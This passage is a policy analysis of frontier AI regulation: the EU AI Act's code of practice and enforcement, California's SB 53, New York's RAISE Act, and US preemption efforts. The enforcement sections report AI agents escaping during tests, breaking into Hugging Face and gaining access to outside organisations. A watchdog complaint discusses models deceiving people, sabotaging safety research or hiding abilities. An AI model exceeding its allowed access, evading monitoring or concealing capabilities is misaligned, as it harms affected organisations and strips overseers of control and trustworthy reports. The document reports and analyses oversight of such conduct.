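In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy, the three largest EU countries, tried to remove all binding rules for foundation models. Taylor Wessing's *AI Act at risk* (2023), a law firm's commentary, reports that opposition to any regulation of these models halted talks at a meeting of member states on 9 November. The firm attributes the three countries' sudden reversal to pressure from national AI companies, particularly France's Mistral and Germany's Aleph Alpha.

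The three governments then proposed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct". Developers would have to publish model cards, but Euractiv's *France, Germany, Italy push for ‘mandatory self-regulation’ for foundation models* (2023) reported that there would be no sanctions at first. The governments' paper, quoted by TechInformed, said the inherent risks lie "in the application of AI systems rather than in the technology ...". IBM had made the same argument, with the same weakness, to the US Senate.

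Mistral was less than a year old, so a fixed compliance cost would have hurt it more than OpenAI or Google. But the proposal would have exempted those two as well, while a size threshold could have protected Mistral without exempting them. In December negotiators chose roughly that approach, with basic documentation duties for all general-purpose models and additional safety duties for the largest. Developers could still use codes to comply with the law, but the codes would not replace it.

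### What the largest models' developers must do

The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP, a tenth of California's later threshold. Article 55 requires the developer of such a model to evaluate it, assess and reduce its systemic risks, protect it against cyberattack, and report serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these developers.

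Those duties are broad, so independent experts wrote a code of practice to fill in the detail. The Commission published it on 10 July 2025. It has chapters on transparency, on copyright, and on safety and security, and only the last is limited to models with systemic risk. That chapter's main requirements are as follows:

- **Framework.** The developer writes a safety framework, sends it to the AI Office and keeps it up to date.
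- **Risk assessment.** It always examines four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. It also looks for others. It may proceed with a model only if the risks are acceptable under criteria it has set out.
- **Model report.** It sends the AI Office its test results and its reasons for releasing the model, normally by launch day.
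- **Outside evaluation.** Independent evaluators test the model, unless it is similar to one already shown to be safe or the developer has searched and found nobody qualified.
- **Incident reports.** A first report is due within two days of a serious disruption to critical infrastructure, and within five days of a serious cybersecurity breach.

If the imaginary company Harrow sold its new model in Europe, it would have to explain to the AI Office why its safeguards are good enough, even though its own engineers doubt that they are. It could launch without waiting for a reply, so this requirement is not a licence. But the AI Act requires more than disclosure, because a developer that honestly reports a serious risk and does nothing to reduce it has still broken the law.

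The rule on acceptable risk also limits how much a company gains by loosening its own policy. OpenAI's clause on rivals and Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite changed voluntary commitments, but neither could change a legal duty for models sold in Europe. Developers still write their own criteria for acceptable risk, as they did under the Seoul commitments, but the AI Office can now challenge them.

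Developers must obey the Act, but they can choose whether to sign the code. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, signers can show compliance by following the code, which will give them less paperwork and more legal certainty. Developers that don't sign must show compliance another way. Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, adds that signers could expect lighter scrutiny and smaller fines.

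### Who signed

About 26 companies were among the first to sign the Commission's AI code, according to Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025). The Commission now lists 21 full signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai are not on the list.

Anthropic said the code reflected principles of transparency and safety that it already supported. In its announcement, OpenAI urged Europe to turn from regulation to building AI. Google signed but warned that parts of the Act and the code could slow approvals, expose trade secrets and hold back European AI.

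Meta refused to sign the EU's AI Code of Practice. Its global affairs chief, Joel Kaplan, said that the code created "legal uncertainties for model developers" and contained measures going "far beyond the scope of the AI Act" (Euronews, *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice*, 2025). The complaint about scope has some basis, because the code requires outside evaluation, while Article 55 of the Act requires evaluation without saying that outsiders must do it. The complaint about legal uncertainty is harder to follow, because the Act binds Meta whether or not it signs, and a company that devises its own proof of compliance can be less sure that the AI Office will accept it.

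Elon Musk's xAI signed the safety and security chapter, which was written for the most dangerous models, but not the chapters on model documentation and copyright. The company said it supported AI safety (The Standard, *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security*) but considered the transparency and copyright rules harmful (Outlook Business, 2025). Its signature is weak evidence of good practice, however, since the Future of Life Institute's reviewers gave the company an F overall a year later.

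### Complaints that the code was too weak or too early

Civil-society groups thought the companies had already won too much. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, which track lobbying, complained in April 2025 that model developers had privileged access to the drafters. Early drafts also listed large-scale discrimination as a risk for developers to assess, but it is not among the four compulsory risks in the final text. The Future Society, a non-profit, objected that the AI Office would receive a model report only when the model was reaching the market. This seems the most serious complaint, because officials who learn of a danger on launch day can act only after people have started using the model. The Future Society's director at the time, Nicolas Moës, is now vice-chair of the scientific panel that advises the AI Office, according to the European Commission.

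In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and Mistral, asked the Commission to suspend the Act's main obligations for two years because they said the rules were unclear and overlapping. Kaplan cited their letter when he announced that Meta would not sign the code, but Mistral signed it despite having asked for the delay. The Commission declined to delay the duties for general-purpose models, which began on 2 August 2025.

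### OpenAI in Brussels and California

In July 2025 OpenAI agreed to undergo outside evaluation and to report incidents to a European authority. In August it asked Governor Newsom to treat developers that had signed the European code, or a testing agreement with a federal agency, as complying with California's rules. OpenAI said overlapping state rules would burden developers without making anyone safer.

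That is a coherent reason to object to duplicate paperwork, but it explains little of the resistance to SB 53, which demanded less than the code. A company that had prepared a European framework and model report would have had little extra to write for California. The timing of the two laws probably explains more. In Europe the duties were about to apply whether or not OpenAI signed, so signing added little burden and offered some protection. California's bill was unfinished, so OpenAI could still influence it, as it had tried to influence the European Act in 2022.

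### The Commission's powers since August 2026

The Commission gained the power to enforce these duties on 2 August 2026. It can now inspect models, restrict their sale and impose fines (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover, or €15 million for companies with a turnover below €500 million. ZDFheute's *KI-Modelle außer Kontrolle?* put OpenAI's maximum at slightly under €400 million, based on 2025 figures. The maximum under SB 53 is $1 million per violation.

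Officials normally start by asking for documents. If the answers are insufficient, they can evaluate the model themselves. A regulation in force since 10 August covers technical access and the choice of outside experts for these evaluations (Future of Life Institute, *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*). Officials can then demand that the developer reduce the risk. A Commission spokesman said on 11 September that the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases (Cornelißen 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). ZDFheute found that Brussels was not considering such a step.

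The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August and describes them as legally binding. One set went to developers of the most advanced models and covered security, outside evaluation and monitoring after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data.

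OpenAI and Anthropic soon faced questions about the Hugging Face breach and about an Anthropic model that had gained access to three organisations during tests. Both companies had volunteered documents, but the AI Office found them insufficient, according to a Euronews report cited in Constantin's *AI must remain under human direction* (2026). On 6 November the AI Office sent further questions. It asked how many incidents had occurred, which were in Europe, which models were responsible and what the companies had changed since, as Diário de Notícias' *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic* reported.

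Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, said the companies had filed incident reports but her officials had learned of some cases from the press. She added that companies sometimes did not know what their agents were doing (ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026)). A reporting duty is of limited use in such cases because a developer can report only what it has noticed.

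According to unnamed sources in Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*, the Commission plans to open formal proceedings against Anthropic and OpenAI as early as December 2026, though the decision could be delayed until January. Publicly, the Commission says only that it has requested information and is assessing the replies.

### Does the Act cover a model that is still in testing?

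Any case would have to address the Act's exemption for research and testing before a model goes on the market. Constantin reported that some lawyers argue the exemption puts the tests outside the AI Office's authority. A Commission official answered that the Act does not apply during testing but does apply if a model escapes and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face (Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*). A court might disagree, since attacking a European company is not the same as offering a model for sale.

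Bloomberg's sources suggested another approach, treating the incidents as a failure to assess risk during internal research. This looks more promising, because Article 55 covers risks that arise from a model's development, and both companies signed a code that commits them to assessing loss of control. But this approach would still be difficult to apply to a model that its developer never released. Also, the Hugging Face breach took place in July, when the duties were in force but the Commission could not yet fine anyone for breaking them.

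Practical limits may matter as much as legal ones. Forty of the AI Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety, according to Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. An EU official told AFP that Europe's dependence on the United States influences enforcement, ZDFheute reported. The EU's cybersecurity agency, which tests leading models itself, waited months for access because the US government had temporarily stopped exports.

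## Mandatory disclosure in the United States, 2025

The United States had a reporting duty for frontier developers well before Europe did, but it lasted less than fifteen months. President Biden created it by executive order on 30 October 2023, using the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets presidents demand information from industry for national defence. A company training a model using more than 10^26 operations had to report its training plans, its protection of the weights and its red-team test results to the Commerce Department. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was 10^23.

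The reports were for officials only, and the order gave the department no power to stop a model. In September 2024 Commerce proposed a rule to make the reports quarterly, but it had not finished the rule when President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. Trump could end the duty without Congress because Biden had created it by executive order. California and New York then passed disclosure laws that made much more of the information public.

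### The case for starting with disclosure

In October 2024 Dean Ball and Daniel Kokotajlo published a joint proposal in TIME. Ball, who later co-wrote the case for entity-based regulation, had opposed SB 1047. Kokotajlo had left OpenAI that year because he no longer trusted it to behave responsibly as its models approached human abilities. They disagreed about how dangerous AI was likely to become, but they both wanted frontier developers to do four things:

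- Tell the public when a model reaches a major new capability, even if the company has not released it.
- Publish the document that sets out how the company wants its models to behave.
- Publish the argument for why a model is safe, so that outside experts can criticise it.
- Protect employees who report dangerous or illegal conduct.

Two people with opposite expectations can both want the evidence, because each expects it to prove the other wrong. Their agreement did not cover what a government should do if the evidence turned out badly, which had been the main dispute over SB 1047.

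The experts Newsom convened after vetoing that bill published their final report in June 2025. They compared AI with industries such as tobacco, where companies knew about harms long before the public did. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026), they called "transparency and independent risk assessment" essential to aligning companies' commercial incentives with the public's welfare. They also favoured whistleblower protections and an incident reporting system. California's legislature adopted most of this in SB 53, but did not require independent risk assessment.

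Supporters of disclosure also argue that tests for dangerous capabilities are still immature. If a legislature fixes a test in law, companies may have to keep running it after researchers have found a better one. A duty to publish whatever tests a company uses does not go out of date in the same way. The published results also help legislators decide whether they need a stricter law.

The argument for prohibiting false statements is that a company that exaggerates its precautions in a voluntary safety report risks little beyond a case under general consumer law. Under a statute that forbids such exaggeration, prosecutors can allege a specific violation, and employees who know the truth can report one.

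### Anthropic's framework of July 2025

Anthropic turned these arguments into a legislative proposal, which it said could work at state, federal or international level. In Anthropic's *The need for transparency in Frontier AI* (2025), the company suggested covering only the largest developers, for example those with about $100 million in annual revenue or $1 billion in yearly spending on research or capital. A covered developer would have these duties:

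- It would write a "secure development framework", Anthropic's term for a safety framework, covering chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harms and harms from models that act against their developer's intentions.
- It would publish the framework, with sensitive details removed, and certify that it was complying.
- It would publish a system card when it released a model, and update the card after any substantial revision.
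- It would break the law if it lied about its compliance.

Anthropic also intended the ban on lying to protect whistleblowers. Existing laws often protect employees who report that their employer has broken the law, so if lying were illegal, those laws would cover a safety researcher who exposed a lie. When Anthropic summarised the proposal again in December, it had added a ban on punishing employees who raised concerns.

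Anthropic warned that rigid government standards would be "especially counterproductive" because evaluation methods become outdated within months. This argument applies best to laws that prescribe particular tests, and is little reason to oppose a law that requires reasonable care and lets the company choose its tests, as the final SB 1047 did.

A developer with a weak framework would comply with the proposal as long as it described the framework honestly. Anthropic had warned of this weakness in 2024. It argued that disclosure would still let the public and policymakers tell responsible developers from irresponsible ones. Political conditions may also have influenced the proposal. Axios described transparency as a "light-touch" approach at a time when the Trump administration had no interest in strict rules.

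### What SB 53 requires

Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. The text archived by AGORA gives large frontier developers, those above the $500 million revenue threshold, more duties than smaller ones.

| Duty | Who has it | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework and follow it | Large developers | Review every year; publish material changes, with reasons, within 30 days |
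| Publish a report on each new or substantially modified model | All frontier developers; large ones add risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators | By launch |
| Send the state summaries of risk assessments for models used internally | Large developers | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the company sets |
| Report critical safety incidents to the state | All frontier developers | Within 15 days of discovery; within 24 hours, to a suitable authority, if death or serious injury is imminent |
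| Make no materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk | All frontier developers; for large ones this includes statements about following their framework | At all times |
| Let safety staff report dangers without retaliation | All frontier developers; large ones also run an anonymous internal channel | Monthly updates to the employee who reported |

The framework must describe how the company approaches ten matters, including its risk thresholds, its use of outside assessors, the security of its model weights and the danger that a model used internally might evade oversight. The act sets no minimum standard for any of them, so a company that never uses outside assessors can apparently comply by saying so.

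Companies may remove trade secrets and security details from what they publish, but they must explain the nature of each removal as far as they safely can and keep the full text for five years. The ban on misleading statements exempts reasonable statements made in good faith, such as an honest mistake in a system card. The exemption does not cover a company's failure to follow its own framework.

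The whistleblower section is stronger than Anthropic's July proposal. It protects employees who assess or manage the risk of critical incidents if they have reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public, or that the company has violated the act. If such an employee sues and shows that reporting contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway. The section does not cover engineers outside safety work, though California's general whistleblower law still applies to them.

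SB 53 defines a "critical safety incident" much more narrowly than the phrase's ordinary meaning. Theft of model weights, tampering with them, and loss of control over a model count only if someone is hurt. Harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about also counts, as does a model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 damaged the company, but no one is known to have been injured. A developer could probably have kept a similar breach from the state without violating SB 53, unless its models had also deceived it in the way the act describes. In August 2026, OpenAI asked California to extend the act.

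Most incident information stays with officials. The reports go to the Office of Emergency Services, California's disaster agency, and are exempt from the state's public records law. From 2027 the office must publish an annual summary with the companies' names removed. Because there are so few frontier developers, it may have to omit much more than their names to keep them anonymous.

Only the attorney general can sue for the civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, and the penalty clause applies only to large developers. Smaller frontier developers must still report incidents, but they face no civil penalty under that clause if they fail to. This spares start-ups a large fine, but it also leaves a small company with a dangerous model under much less pressure to report.

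### How New York's RAISE Act changed

New York's legislature passed a stricter bill, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, in June 2025. Assemblymember Alex Bores and Senator Andrew Gounardes, both Democrats, sponsored it. When Bores introduced the bill, he said companies should have a safety plan, let a third party review it, not fire employees who flag risks, and disclose major incidents. MultiState reports that legislators removed the audit and whistleblower provisions before the final votes. Bores's office thought New York's labour law already covered most of the conduct in the whistleblower section.

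The June text of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) would have barred a large developer from deploying a frontier model if doing so "would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm". No American disclosure law has kept this prohibition. It did not depend on the developer's opinion, because the attorney general could have asked a court to judge the risk and issue an injunction. MultiState describes it more narrowly, as a ban on releasing a model that the developer itself had determined to be too dangerous. The prohibition was similar to one in SB 1047, which Newsom had vetoed nine months earlier.

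Governor Kathy Hochul, a Democrat, had until the end of the year to act on the bill. Axios reported in *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (2025) that she crossed out the original text and substituted language nearly identical to SB 53. Legislators then won back some of their provisions, according to *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (City & State, 2025). Hochul signed the original bill on 19 December on the understanding that the legislature would pass the agreed changes, and she signed those changes on 27 March 2026. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

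| | RAISE, June 2025 | RAISE, final | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Over 10^26 operations and $100 million in computing cost, plus some smaller models trained on their outputs | Over 10^26 operations | Over 10^26 operations |
| Dangerous models | Release prohibited if the risk is unreasonable | No prohibition | No prohibition |
| Deadline for incidents | 72 hours | 72 hours; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 15 days; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent |
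| Maximum penalty | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million |
| Recipient of incident reports | Attorney general and homeland security division | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Office of Emergency Services |

The 72-hour deadline was the legislators' most visible success, but the final law gives developers fewer events to report. The June text would have required them to report a model's unrequested autonomous behaviour, or a critical failure of their own controls, if it gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm, even if nobody had been hurt. The final law uses California's narrower definition, as the law firm Wiley explains in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Developers must therefore report a disaster to New York sooner than to California, but they may not have to report a near miss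 to either state.

Other additions may matter more in the long run. Large developers must file a statement of their ownership and contacts every two years and pay the new office's costs. The amending bill that the New York State Legislature received in January prohibited them from operating a frontier model in the state without a current statement. This resembles the registration Altman offered the Senate in 2023 as an alternative to licensing, though Wiley puts the office's penalty for failing to file at only $1,000 a day. The office can also write rules, including further reporting requirements, so it could require developers to report near misses without new legislation.

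Hochul's stated reason for the rewrite was that the bill would "impose broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). That is a fair criticism of the release ban, because the June text did not define an unreasonable risk. It is a much weaker reason for cutting the largest penalty by nine-tenths, because a large fine for failing to publish a document need not make the law's requirements unclear.

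### Who supported the two laws

Anthropic endorsed SB 53 in September 2025, before the legislature's final vote. Jack Clark, one of its founders, had written in June that the company had no official position on the New York bill and that he worried about the bill's breadth and its effect on smaller companies. The concern about small companies looks exaggerated, because the June bill would have covered only developers that had spent more than $100 million on computing for frontier models.

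OpenAI neither endorsed nor formally opposed SB 53. Its strategy chief, Jason Kwon, said it had only submitted "comments for harmonization with other standards", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas*. Those comments included its August request that California accept the European code or a federal testing agreement instead. If California had agreed, OpenAI could have satisfied the state without following SB 53's requirements. The request was much more than a technical comment, although OpenAI never asked Newsom to veto the bill.

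Kwon was responding to Encode, one of the bill's sponsors, which had complained about a subpoena from OpenAI. He said OpenAI had sent it as part of its lawsuit with Elon Musk, because it suspected Encode of having links to OpenAI's competitors. The Midas Project, an AI watchdog group, received a nearly identical demand, which covered its communications with journalists. Whatever the legal purpose, small organisations had to spend time and money on a dispute with a very large company they were criticising.

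Meta did not endorse SB 53 while the legislature was debating it, and in August it set up a political committee to support California candidates who favoured lighter rules for AI. After Newsom signed the bill, Meta called the law a positive step towards balanced regulation, but that praise is poor evidence that the company had wanted a law.

Andreessen Horowitz opposed both laws. It acknowledged that SB 53 took some account of start-ups, but objected to a state regulating how companies develop AI. In October 2025, Transformer's *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch* named the firm among the opponents of the New York bill and reported that one industry campaign group had spent at least $300,000 opposing AI regulation in the state that year.

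The firm also helped fund Leading the Future, a political committee that ran advertisements against Bores when he stood for Congress. According to IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*, the committee called an earlier version of his bill an example of "patchwork, uninformed, and bureaucratic state laws". OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, was another major donor, in a personal capacity. When Hochul signed the act, OpenAI praised it as "a big step in the right direction", according to Global Relay, but repeated that it preferred a federal standard. Anthropic also supported the act at that point. Both companies were praising the version Hochul had agreed to, which had no release ban, so their statements do not show that they would have accepted the June text.

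Encode and the Secure AI Project gave SB 53 its clearest support by sponsoring it, but safety groups did not necessarily think disclosure was enough. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil-liberties group, welcomed both laws but called them "the starting point, not the finish line". Many supporters wanted independent audits next, and Illinois legislators took up that idea in SB 315.

### What companies disclosed before and after SB 53

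The best evidence of what companies publish without a legal duty comes from an annual index run by researchers at Stanford, Berkeley, Princeton and MIT. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators. Thirty-four concern the data, labour and computing used to build a company's main model, 30 concern the model itself and its risks, and 36 concern its distribution and use. One indicator is whether the company measures and discloses the overlap between its training data and the tests it reports, because a model trained on the answers may score well without having the skill being tested.

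The researchers asked each company for a report on its practices, and most supplied one. For the six that did not, the researchers collected the information themselves, using AI agents to search and checking each result by hand. The average score was about 41 out of 100. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney, an image-generation company, each scored 14. Anthropic, Google, Amazon, OpenAI and Meta were in a middle group that averaged 36.

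The average was 58 in 2024, but the researchers have since replaced many of the indicators, so the size of the fall is uncertain. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* gives the same caution. The new indicators also affect comparisons for individual companies, but they probably don't explain all of Meta's drop from 60 to 31, since Amazon lost only two points and Anthropic five. Some companies stopped publishing information they had previously disclosed. AI21 Labs, one of the highest scorers, disclosed its training compute and energy use in 2024 but withheld them in 2025.

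SB 53 would correct only part of this. Companies were most secretive about training data, computing and the effects of their models after release, and the act requires them to publish almost nothing about these. They were already fairly open about tests for dangerous capabilities, but Wan and colleagues often found too little detail for anyone else to repeat the tests, and no company adequately disclosed how much the tests overlapped with its training data. SB 53 requires summaries of results, which a company can supply without fixing either problem. New York's June bill would have made developers keep test records detailed enough for a third party to replicate the procedure, but the final act omits this requirement.

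Shortly before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework, one of the first written for the act. The framework covers cyberattacks, sabotage by AI systems, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. It explains how the company grades its models against these risks, protects their weights and responds to incidents. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy remains separate and voluntary.

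Anthropic had said SB 53 would ensure that safety commitments "can't be abandoned quietly later". In February 2026 it openly dropped the pledge to pause from its Responsible Scaling Policy. SB 53 gave the attorney general no obvious way to object, because the pledge was in a voluntary document. A company can therefore keep its most demanding promises outside the framework that binds it. It may do this honestly, because it wants to aim higher than it can guarantee, but readers need to know whether a promise is in the binding framework or a voluntary document.

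### The first alleged violation

On 10 February 2026 Fortune reported the first public accusation that a company had broken SB 53 (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*). The Midas Project's complaint concerned GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI had released the week before and the first it had classed as a "high" cybersecurity risk. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI's Preparedness Framework required special safeguards to stop such a model from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities, and that OpenAI had released the model without them.

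OpenAI denied any violation. It said the safeguards were necessary only if a model combined high cyber risk with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. It had found no such autonomy in GPT-5.3-Codex, based on its tests and the judgment of internal experts. It accepted that the framework's wording was ambiguous and said it had clarified the meaning in the model's system card.

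The Midas Project replied that OpenAI could not prove the model lacked that autonomy, since an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had led public rankings for completing long tasks unaided. OpenAI conceded that it had no definitive test for long-range autonomy and relied on proxies. Nathan Calvin of Encode said the relevant documents did not look ambiguous to him. Both groups had received subpoenas from OpenAI a few months earlier, so neither was neutral, but anyone can check their argument against OpenAI's published documents.

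OpenAI's reading may be correct, but its position is uncomfortable because it explained the rule in the same document that announced the model's release. It could have amended the framework beforehand, which under SB 53 requires little more than publishing the change and a reason for it. Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, called the alleged violation "especially embarrassing given how low the floor SB 53 sets is". Courts often interpret an unclear contract against the party that wrote it, but SB 53 has no similar rule for safety frameworks, so a vague framework may be easier to defend than a precise one.

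The attorney general's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the law but would not confirm or deny an investigation. Even without a ruling, the episode supports part of the case for disclosure. A small non-profit could compare a company's promise with its conduct within days of a launch, and the company had to answer in public. Before January 2026, the same comparison could have led only to bad publicity.

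### Disclosing a danger and releasing the model anyway

A company can comply with SB 53, say plainly that its model is dangerous, and release it. Suppose Harrow, the imaginary developer with a cyber-capable model and doubtful safeguards, has promised in its published framework to hold such a model back until the safeguards pass a further test. It has these choices:

- Harrow launches without the test. It has broken its own framework and risks a penalty of up to $1 million.
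- It tells the public that the safeguards are strong, although its managers know that the engineers doubt them. It has probably made a misleading statement, and a safety engineer who reports this to the attorney general has legal protection.
- It removes the promise from the framework the night before launch. It must publish the change and a justification within 30 days, which could be four weeks after customers start using the model.
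- It removes the promise, publishes the change at once and describes the danger accurately in its launch report. It has complied with the act.

The act thus punishes dishonesty and broken promises, so a company can avoid both charges by promising little and admitting a lot. The penalty may not deter even a plain violation. If waiting for the test would cost Harrow $20 million in sales, violating the act once would save it $19 million, even after paying the maximum fine of $1 million.

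Defenders of disclosure can reply that the fine is only one consequence. A business customer may refuse to buy a model whose developer calls its safeguards weak, and an insurer may raise Harrow's premium. If criminals later use the model in an attack, the victims' lawyers can cite the launch report as proof that Harrow foresaw the danger. Knowing this, Harrow's lawyers might well advise delaying the launch. Legislators would also have an unusually clear reason to pass a stricter law.

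Pressure from customers, lawsuits and publicity works best on dangers to people who deal with the company. A customer has much less reason to care whether a model could help a stranger attack a water utility, particularly if it is the best coding tool on the market. Lawsuits come after the harm, and a company could not pay for a large enough catastrophe. Fear of lawsuits can also weaken disclosure by encouraging a company to run fewer tests or describe the results more vaguely. Publicity becomes less effective if every leading developer reports similar risks, since customers then have no safer product to choose.

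The objection is therefore correct about catastrophic risks, and the release ban in New York's June bill was the most direct answer to it. Under the ban, a developer's accurate admission of unreasonable risk would have become evidence for an injunction. But this would also have given companies a stronger reason not to admit the risk. Such a ban needs someone other than the developer to look for the danger, and neither California nor New York required that in 2025.

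## State laws or one federal standard, 2025 to mid-2026

While legislators in California and New York were writing their disclosure laws, the largest AI companies were asking the federal government to override such laws. Congress can do this through preemption, in which federal law overrides state law. It can replace state rules with national ones, or remove them and put nothing binding in their place. OpenAI has asked for something close to each of these options, about fifteen months apart.

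### OpenAI's bargain of March 2025

In early 2025 the Trump administration invited proposals for an AI action plan. In OpenAI's submission of 13 March, Lehane (2025), its head of global affairs, proposed that developers cooperate with a federal office "on a purely voluntary and optional basis", keeping it informed about risks and testing models at secure government sites. In return, participating developers would receive protection from liability, including preemption of state rules on frontier model security. Lehane gave SB 1047 as an example of such rules.

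A developer could therefore have avoided binding state rules by joining a scheme that required very little of it. Less than two years earlier, Altman had asked the Senate to introduce revocable licences.

Lehane justified the request by citing "781 and counting" AI-related bills in the states. That count greatly overstated the problem he wanted to solve, because it included AI bills of every kind, while he asked for relief only on frontier model security, where no state yet had a law. He also argued that state laws would burden American companies more than Chinese ones, because states can enforce them more easily against domestic companies. Much the same is true of a federal law, so this is a better argument against regulation in general than for moving it to the federal level.

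OpenAI was not alone. Google asked the administration to preempt "a chaotic patchwork of state-level rules on frontier AI development", TechTarget reported.

Altman took a similar position in his Senate testimony on 8 May. Senator Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chaired the hearing, asked what would happen if America created a "heavy-handed prior approval" process for AI, and Altman called the idea disastrous. According to the Tech Policy Press transcript, his main reason was the danger of restricting training data, chip production and products. He said little about safety tests, except that he was nervous about "standards being set too early" and wanted the industry to work them out first. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, who had endorsed a licensing plan in 2023, agreed and also warned against state approval requirements.

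Senator Brian Schatz, a Democrat, then asked Altman whether self-regulation was enough. Altman said no, and that "some policy is good", but that he had become more afraid of policy going too far as he "learned more about how the world works". He gave the senators no further explanation. Goldman (2025), in *Sam Altman urges lawmakers against regulations that could ‘slow down’ U.S*, noted that AI safety came up dozens of times in Altman's 2023 testimony but was absent this time.

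Cruz had asked a leading question, but Altman didn't distinguish in his answer between a heavy-handed process and a narrow licence. His 2023 proposal applied to models much more capable than GPT-4. Such models were two years closer by 2025, so his original reasoning should have made a licence more urgent.

### The ten-year moratorium

That spring the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from regulating AI for ten years. Senate rules bar provisions from such bills if they are mainly about something other than the budget. As Inside Privacy explains, Cruz therefore rewrote the ban so that states would have to pause their AI rules to remain eligible for additional federal broadband funding. Reason's *Senate Votes 99–1 To Remove AI Moratorium from 'Big, Beautiful Bill'* puts the new funding at $500 million.

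The measure was the top priority for companies including Microsoft and Meta, according to Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump’s Tax Bill* (2025). Two White House technology advisers, David Sacks and Michael Kratsios, also supported it. Forty state attorneys general, 17 Republican governors and legislators from all 50 states opposed it. Axios (2025) reported that some Republican senators thought their own states had valuable AI laws and disliked putting popular internet grants at risk.

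Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, worried that the moratorium would block state laws on children's safety and privacy. She and Cruz agreed to shorten it to five years and exempt some of those laws. Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on Cruz's committee, told IAPP that the compromise "does nothing to protect kids or consumers" and would shield AI and social media companies from lawsuits. The deal collapsed during an all-night session, and on 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium. Only Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, voted to keep it.

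The 99-1 margin exaggerates the opposition, because Cruz voted to remove his own provision once it had plainly failed. The moratorium also came with no federal standard, and Cantwell said after the vote that removing it would let Congress work on a national framework, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*. The vote is therefore good evidence that the Senate would not block state laws without setting national rules, but weak evidence of how it would treat preemption if real national rules came with it.

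### A similar offer to California

Six weeks after the vote, OpenAI offered Governor Newsom a version of its March bargain. In its August letter, it proposed the European code or a federal testing agreement as a substitute for California's own requirements. Lehane (2025), in *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*, did not say that the state should check whether a company kept to the code or agreement.

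The two routes were very unequal. The European code was backed by a binding law, while an agreement with CAISI, the federal testing office, was voluntary and covered tests of capabilities relevant to national security. Such an agreement would not necessarily have required a developer to publish a safety framework or protect whistleblowers, so a company that disliked disclosure could have chosen CAISI.

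Lehane's best point was that federal agencies, unlike a state, can run tests that depend on classified information. That is true, but SB 53 required companies to publish their own results and did not require California to test anything. In his public summary, OpenAI (2025), he also urged the state to exempt small developers, but SB 53's compute threshold already exempted almost all of them.

### The executive order of December 2025

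President Trump tried next to restrain the states without Congress. On 11 December he signed Executive Order 14365, whose text is in the Federal Register's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). It called for a "minimally burdensome" national framework and used several means to get there:

- The attorney general would set up a task force within 30 days to challenge state AI laws in court, according to ArentFox Schiff's *White House Issues Executive Order Seeking a National AI Policy Framework*.
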